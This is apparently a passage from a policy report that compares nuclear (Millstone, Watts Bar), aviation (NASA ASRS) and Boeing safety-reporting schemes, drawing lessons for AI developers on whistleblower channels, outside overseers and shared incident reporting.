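| 30 March 1996 | It shuts Unit 3 because valves that help seal the reactor building do not meet NRC requirements |
| June 1996 | The NRC places all three units in a category that needs the Commission's permission to restart |
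| 24 October 1996 | The NRC orders an overhaul of how Northeast handles employee concerns |
| 15 June 1998 | The Commission authorises Unit 3 to restart |
| July 1998 | Unit 3 restarts |

The reactors were already shut down, for refuelling or technical reasons, when the NRC issued its order on employee concerns. The agency therefore only had to refuse permission to restart them, which is much easier for a regulator to defend than closing a working plant over retaliation alone.

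### The order of October 1996

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) gave Northeast 60 days to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing discrimination, and 30 days to propose an independent organisation to oversee the plan. Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants, which the NRC conditionally approved in April 1997 after reviewing the qualifications of its staff and interviewing them by telephone.

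Several terms protected the consultants' independence. The consultants could not have previously worked on the activities they would oversee, and they had free access to the site. They reported to Northeast and the NRC at the same time, at least once a quarter, so the company could not soften a finding before the regulator saw it. Northeast also had to respond to every recommendation. By April 1998, it had answered all but four of about 111. The consultants fully accepted 43 of the answers, accepted 24 but wanted to monitor the results, and were still evaluating 40.

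Northeast paid the consultants, which could have encouraged them to write friendly reports in the hope of more work. To prevent this, their contract barred them from working for any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order ended. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, judged that the consultants had been suitably critical and supported lifting the ban so that Northeast could keep using them. Lifting it made sense for one trusted firm, but if consultants expect regulators to waive such a ban, the ban gives them less reason to be critical.

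The NRC also set rules for how the consultants should handle safety concerns that workers brought to them. They first had to encourage the worker to tell the company, then the NRC. If the worker refused both, they had to accept the report and forward it to the NRC. They could withhold the worker's name from the company but not from the NRC. AI developers could give outside assessors a similar rule, because an engineer who tells an assessor about a skipped test may not realise that she has made no formal report.

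### Retaliation during the recovery

Northeast began carrying out its plan in February 1997. It increased the program's staff to about 25, roughly 15 of them contractors, and set up an employee panel to monitor the program and survey the workforce. That July, the consultants still found that staff were failing to follow the program's manual and that some workers were losing confidence in the program.

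New retaliation complaints also arose that summer. Northeast disciplined current and former training staff, which led to allegations of discrimination. It also took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided the action had been inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated both cases.

Northeast responded by creating an Executive Review Board. Before a manager could reprimand someone in writing, suspend, demote or dismiss them, the board checked whether the action might be retaliation or might discourage others from raising concerns. Its four members were the vice president of operations, the human resources director, the contracts manager and the manager responsible for the work environment. The chair of the employee panel and a lawyer also attended.

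This prior review may be the most useful of Northeast's changes for an AI developer. Most anti-retaliation policies take effect only after an employee has lost her job and complained, whereas a review beforehand can stop a bad decision while it is still easy to reverse. It would also have required OpenAI to ask, before it dismissed three safety staff in 2026, whether it had treated similar conduct by other employees the same way.

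The board's members were senior managers, who might hesitate to overrule a colleague. The board also can't easily protect an anonymous reporter, since it doesn't know that she made a report. If the concerns program told the board, the manager proposing to dismiss her might find out too. One solution is for the board to review every serious disciplinary case in the same way, by asking how the company has treated others for the same offence.

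### How the NRC judged recovery

Northeast set four criteria for restart:

1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Managers evaluate, rank and resolve them effectively.
3. The concerns program deals effectively with issues that employees can't resolve elsewhere.
4. Managers find and correct groups in which people are afraid to speak.

Little Harbor assessed the four criteria using 12 attributes of a good safety culture, which it graded from red (significant weakness) through three shades of yellow to green (world class). It considered red and the lowest yellow unacceptable for restart. Its evidence included interviews with 239 workers in summer 1997 and 298 in February 1998, chosen to cover every department. By April 1998, it rated all four acceptable, and 88 per cent of the program users it contacted said they would use the program again.

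To check these ratings, NRC staff read 18 of the program's case files. They found the investigations unbiased and their conclusions well supported, although the program had closed one case too early. They also compared the reports each organisation received.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with Northeast | 96 | 199 |
| Share that Northeast substantiated by April 1998 | 55% | 55% |
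| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Share of closed allegations that the NRC substantiated | 28% | 20% |

Millstone had more allegations in 1997 than any other American nuclear plant, so it would have failed if the NRC had required allegations to fall. NRC staff instead noted that Northeast was receiving far more concerns than the NRC was receiving allegations. Northeast's share of all reports rose from 57 per cent to 73 per cent, which suggests that workers were becoming more willing to use the internal channel. The shares are approximate, since a worker could send the same concern to both Northeast and the NRC. Northeast substantiated about the same proportion of concerns in both years, so the extra concerns seem to have been as well founded as the earlier ones.

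A less reliable measure was the number of "focus areas", groups in which people had difficulty raising concerns. Northeast reported that this number fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998, but it had stopped counting groups whose problems it caught early. The NRC accepted this approach but warned that the count might no longer be a useful measure.

After the restart, Little Harbor continued its monitoring, and the NRC carried out two more week-long evaluations. In January 1999, NRC staff recommended ending the order, though they still saw "some fragility" in the arrangements. A commissioner who voted to end it cited Northeast's planned outside audits as one of his reasons (NRC, 1999).

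### Watts Bar: a program that workers didn't trust

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, had a concerns program at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. Since 2009, it had been under an NRC order to correct earlier problems with the work environment at its three nuclear sites. Yet the NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), a letter dated 23 March, concluded that Watts Bar's operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The NRC had found no serious safety violations, but it was worried that people outside the control room were putting undue pressure on the operators, and that managers had not fully acted on warnings from several sources, including the concerns program.

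Consultants for TVA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then reviewed more than 400 interviews. The inspector general's *Request for Final Action* (2017) reports that workers' distrust of management extended to the concerns program itself. In a 2013 survey, Watts Bar had ranked in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety-conscious work environment. In 2015, TVA used a different survey firm, which had no record of assessing nuclear safety culture, and cited the results as evidence of improvement.

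One manager said a senior leader had told him to discipline a subordinate for failing to control how his team answered a survey. An AI developer that surveys its staff about a reporting channel would need to stop managers from seeing or influencing their own teams' answers.

TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) proposed 51 actions. The consultants doubted that these would have a lasting effect, because TVA had attributed the problem largely to poor communication, whereas employees were describing harassment and retaliation. TVA's managers questioned the review's methods but generally agreed with the consultants' recommendations and acknowledged their role in creating the problem.

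Watts Bar had 34 allegations in 2016, the most in the country. The monthly rate rose from 2.25 in the first eight months to 4 in the last four months, after TVA had taken many corrective actions, which worried the inspector general. The NRC could interpret a similarly high count at Millstone more favourably because it also knew how many concerns workers were taking to the company. The NRC was still reviewing Watts Bar's progress in October 2018, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Holding Public Meeting on Status of TVA's Work Environment* (2018).

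### Recent allegation figures

In 2024, the NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, other licensed facilities and their suppliers, down from 268 in 2023. It substantiated 18 per cent of the reactor allegations it closed. Discrimination was among the most common subjects. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the discrimination concerns raised in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

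St. Lucie, in Florida, stood out, with four allegations in 2023, 21 in 2024 and three in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The NRC confirmed that St. Lucie's operations department had a chilled work environment, as it had found at Watts Bar. The count alone can't show whether allegations fell in 2025 because the plant solved the problem or because workers gave up reporting. Millstone now has one to three allegations a year.

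### A procedure for technical disagreement

The NRC also has a procedure for its own staff to raise technical disagreements, called the differing professional opinion. An engineer who thinks the agency has set a safety limit too high, for example, normally discusses it with her managers first. If that fails, she submits a written statement of the agency's position, her own view and the likely consequences if the agency is wrong.

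A senior manager then appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, including one from a list the engineer provides. The panel examines the evidence and makes recommendations, and the manager makes a decision and explains it. The engineer can appeal to the agency's top management.

A panel would suit an AI engineer who thinks her company's danger threshold is too high. Under OpenAI's separate track for AI safety concerns, Compliance checks whether the right people made a decision with enough information, whereas a panel would consider whether the decision was right. If the engineer could suggest a member, managers would find it harder to fill the panel with people who already disagree with her.

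Under this procedure, management still makes the final decision, and a small developer may have no qualified expert who wasn't involved in the original decision. A review can take months, so a developer would need a much shorter deadline before a launch. Breaches would still need a separate investigation.

### What depended on the NRC

Northeast had known about its problems since 1991 but made major changes only when it could not restart its reactors without them. This is strong evidence that the NRC's power mattered, though new managers also took over in late 1996 and may deserve some of the credit.

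A fine would probably have had much less effect than the shutdown, which kept Unit 3 offline for more than two years. Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations* reported a proposed penalty of $2.1 million, which would have been the NRC's largest. A reactor of 1,150 megawatts, about the size of Unit 3, produces 27,600 megawatt-hours a day, so at an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour, it would earn the amount of the fine in about two and a half days.

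The NRC could also reject Northeast's choice of consultants and decide when their work was finished. No AI developer faces a regulator with quite the same combination of powers. California's SB 53 doesn't require a company to get the state's permission before putting a model back into use. The European Commission's power to order a recall is closer to the NRC's authority.

A regulator with this much power can also give managers a reason to hide problems. At Watts Bar, a member of a team investigating fire protection failures said three site leaders had resisted naming safety culture as a cause because they feared the NRC would refuse to license the plant's second reactor. A regulator can reduce this incentive by treating concealment more severely than a problem the company reports itself.

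### What a developer could adopt alone

An AI developer can create a concerns program, review dismissals in advance and set up panels for technical disagreements without anyone's permission. Millstone's program handled roughly eight concerns a year per staff member. At that rate, a developer that expected 50 reports of all kinds a year might need about six staff rather than 25, and fewer if human resources handled the ordinary workplace complaints.

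An AI developer could also hire outside overseers on terms like Little Harbor's, with free access to relevant records, a one-year ban on further work, and a duty to send findings to the board and management at the same time. The board's safety committee could hold the contract so that executives couldn't dismiss overseers whose findings they disliked.

The condition for restart is much harder to copy, because Northeast could not waive it. A developer could promise not to deploy a model until its overseers were satisfied that staff could report breaches safely, but it could withdraw that promise when a delay became expensive. Anthropic has already dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind.

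## Safety reporting in aviation and aerospace: NASA's schemes and Boeing's Speak Up program

American pilots can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has no power to punish them or their airline, and it passes on what it learns without the names. Boeing employees report problems to their own employer through its Speak Up program. Boeing can investigate and correct what they report, but in 2024 an expert panel found that employees distrusted the program's anonymity.

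### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

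The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting program in 1975. Because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pilots had good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. Within months, it agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still provides funding and offers people who file reports some protection from penalties, while NASA runs the system as an independent third party, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

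### How NASA removes the name

Every report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts include experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the parties named in the report, and eventually destroys the original report.

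A report to ASRS therefore starts out confidential and becomes anonymous once NASA removes the identification strip. After that, NASA can't contact the reporter, even to say that the problem has been fixed.

The exceptions are reports of crimes, which NASA sends to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents, which it sends to the FAA and the federal accident investigators. The names stay on both kinds of report. The FAA said in its 2021 guidance that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

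### A limited protection from penalties

The returned strip also proves when the pilot reported. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a person who broke an aviation rule can avoid a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
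- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude on 2 March, and a controller tells the FAA. If she reports to NASA by 12 March and meets the other conditions, the FAA may still find that she broke the rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She doesn't get this protection if she ignored the altitude on purpose to save time. The protection covers only the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't stop her airline from disciplining her.

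The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports, and not to use them in enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. It can still act on information from other sources, so the waiver is useful to people who file reports.

### From reports to alerts

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. When analysts find a hazard that needs action, they send an alert to an organisation with the authority to address it. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. A quarter of the alerts concerned the condition of airports. NASA issues the most urgent alerts as bulletins and the rest as notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call.

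In one case, NASA warned Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but it agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. In another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting, and arranged a correction. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful, because NASA publishes many of them in a searchable database and uses them in research and a monthly newsletter.

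NASA officials treat the number of alerts as one benchmark of success, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). The share of alerts that led to a correction would be a better benchmark, since NASA can't order anybody to act. NASA also warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. If a mechanic reported that her airline kept forgetting a required inspection, NASA would delete the details that identified the parties and might alert the FAA to the hazard, but it would not investigate or punish the airline.

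### Boeing's program and the expert panel

Boeing launched Speak Up in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Employees can use it to report concerns about product safety, workplace safety, production quality and business ethics. A 2020 law required a panel of independent experts to review the company's safety culture. The panel held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, and analysed seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. It reported its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

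Employees distrusted Speak Up's anonymity and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. This may work well when the manager is good, but the panel could not confirm that managers recorded the problems or that anyone resolved them systematically. Employees were also unsure which of several reporting systems to use, and those who did report were not consistently told the outcome.

The panel was especially concerned that managers who decided on pay, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain. Some employees hesitated to report because they feared retaliation. The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough to give them confidence.

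The panel gave no figure for how many people held these views. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal staff had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded, so the interviews could understate the distrust.

About 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, inspect aircraft and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Like evaluators at an AI developer, they judge their employer's product against a safety standard while their employer sets their pay. Boeing had moved unit members into a separate management structure to protect them from interference. The panel considered this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs. Some unit members reported being reassigned without having asked.

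| | ASRS | Speak Up |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA | Boeing |
| What happens to the name | NASA returns it and keeps no copy, except for crimes and accidents | Boeing offers confidential and anonymous reporting |
| Protection | FAA waives some penalties for accidental violations | Boeing promises not to retaliate |
| Who investigates | Nobody at NASA; other bodies may | Boeing staff |
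| What the reporter hears | Receipt only | Status updates, since Boeing's recent changes |

### Changes since the review

The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the company trained everyone involved in handling reports and gave reporters a private page where they can follow their cases. Boeing also stopped assigning reports to the reporter's direct manager. This change is useful but narrower than the panel's concern, because a more senior manager in the same chain could presumably still receive the case.

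The best recent figures come from an annual survey of unit members, which an outside company conducts for Boeing under FAA oversight. In 2022, 13.9 per cent said they had experienced interference in the previous 12 months, compared with 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024. Boeing reports a statistically significant improvement between 2022 and 2025. But the 2024 figure still represents over 50 people, since the survey went to more than 900 and 67 per cent responded. The survey leaves out most of the workforce, including the mechanics who might use Speak Up.

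In one case of interference, the FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the member had already concluded that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for this and other violations, all from September 2023 to February 2024, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). In July 2026 the FAA returned to Boeing the authority to certify its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

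The regulator's judgement is less reassuring because it lacks a good record of checking Boeing's safety systems. In October 2024, a government inspector general found that the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). Two former Boeing managers interviewed for Zonebourse's *Boeing : huit ans après les crashs des 737 MAX* in 2026 thought the underlying problems remained. Boeing told the same outlet that its customers, employees and others could see improvements.

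In November 2026, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports may lose touch with the factory floor, where difficult information usually surfaces first. He also stressed the need to protect people who speak up (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). A day earlier, Boeing's commercial division had said it would cut 5 per cent of its workforce. There is no evidence that Boeing will choose people for layoffs because they made reports, but employees who have read the panel's finding about furlough rankings may well worry that it will.

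### Whether more reports mean trust or trouble

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Employees submitted over 500 per cent more Speak Up reports in January and February than in the same months of 2023. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) attributes the rise to greater efforts to encourage reporting. AirInsight asked in *The Daily Boeing* (2024) whether the rise reflected a better culture or a surge in concerns after the accident.

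According to Boeing's later figures, reports rose by 220 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. If employees made 100 reports in 2023, spread evenly over the year at about eight a month, they would have made over 50 a month in January and February 2024, about 22 a month for the rest of that year, and about 33 a month in 2025. Monthly reports fell by more than half after the first surge, but stayed above their 2023 level and rose again in 2025.

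The accident probably caused much of the surge, but reports had already doubled in a year before it happened, according to Boeing's *2023 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023). The lasting increase could mean that employees trusted the program more or that they had more problems to report. FAA investigators found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory and the plant that supplied its fuselages.

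The same question applies to NASA's ASRS. NASA called the surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But its yearly totals suggest that reports rose because pilots were flying more again. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and by 2023 they had almost returned to the 2019 level. Reports per flight would be a much better measure of trust than the total.

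A company can also ask when the reporter first noticed the problem. If a campaign to encourage reporting brings in faults that people have known about for years, they have probably become more willing to speak, but if most of the faults began last month, the product may be getting worse. An AI developer could add this question to its form, though it would need to ask for a rough period because an exact date might help identify the reporter. As with corporate hotlines, the developer would also need to know how many reports proved correct.

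### What happened to the engineers' requests on Columbia

NASA created a separate scheme for its own staff and contractors, the NASA Safety Reporting System, in 1987, the year after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets had argued the night before against launching in such cold weather. The system gave people another way to report a hazard if they had already reported it without result or feared reprisals. An outside contractor receives the reports and removes the names before passing them to NASA's safety office.

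That system had existed for more than 15 years when a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to see how badly the foam had damaged it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, identified three separate requests for images, none of which succeeded. Managers looked for a formal requirement for the pictures, didn't find one, and dropped the matter. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

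One engineer drafted an email objecting strongly to the refusal but never sent it. He told the board that he hadn't wanted to go over his managers' heads. An anonymous report might have spared him that choice, but the managers would have learned little from it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring had a similar problem.

The board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without the images that managers had refused to obtain. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it refused to delay a launch until an evaluator showed that an untested filter was dangerous. The launch team should instead have to show that the filter passed its tests.

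The board also recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Similarly, a committee of an AI developer's board of directors could appoint an official with the sole power to let a team skip a required test.

### What a shared scheme for AI developers would need

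The lesson of the 1974 crash applies well to AI. Suppose an engineer discovers that changing one setting makes her company's monitoring system miss most of its AI agents' activity. Her colleagues fix the fault within a day. If other developers use similar software, they may have the same fault, and a third party could warn them without naming her company.

The third party would need secure premises and technical staff able to recognise such a fault. It should have no power to punish anyone and should not depend on the developers for money. A government research agency like NASA suits this role better than a private evaluator that relies on developers for access. NASA also runs a scheme of this kind for railways, and American healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed their own reporting systems.

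Staff would also need permission to report to the third party, especially if it were a private organisation. A law or an agreement among all the developers would have to allow these reports and forbid employers from trying to find out who wrote them. Each developer should name someone to receive alerts, and that person should have to reply by a fixed date.

Companies could supply many of the reports to an outside body themselves. The FAA lets organisations send copies of reports from their internal systems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so an employee doesn't have to choose between the two. An AI developer could investigate a report as usual and send the outside body a copy with the reporter's name removed.

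The scheme would have to invite reports of small mistakes and near misses as well as breaches. If staff reported at the same rate as they report product safety issues to ordinary corporate hotlines, ten developers with 3,000 staff each would produce three or four reports a year in total, far too few to reveal a pattern.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Thousands of pilots use the same airports and fly the same types of aircraft, so a report about a confusing taxiway could have come from any of them. But perhaps only five people know about a particular fault in an AI developer's monitoring system. Even if the third party left the company's name out of its alert, the reporting engineer's manager might recognise the incident immediately. Analysts could prevent this by also removing the software, the setting and the date, but other developers would then have nothing to check.

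The report could also contain far more sensitive information than an aviation report about the position of a painted X at Los Angeles airport, so the third party might have to tell developers what to test without explaining how the fault was discovered.

Protection from penalties is even harder to copy. The FAA can offer pilots valuable protection because it controls the penalty they fear. An AI engineer usually fears her employer, and no regulator can promise that she will keep her job or unvested equity. She also doesn't need a waiver from California's fines, because the state would impose them on the developer.

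California could offer the waiver to developers instead. The state might still record an accidental breach but drop the fine if the company reported it within ten days, had no recent violations and had corrected the fault. That would give managers a reason to welcome an employee's report before the deadline passed. They might also be tempted to describe a deliberate decision as an oversight, so somebody with access to the company's messages would have to check. NASA doesn't do this checking for the FAA, and staff would soon see a third party that did as another investigator.
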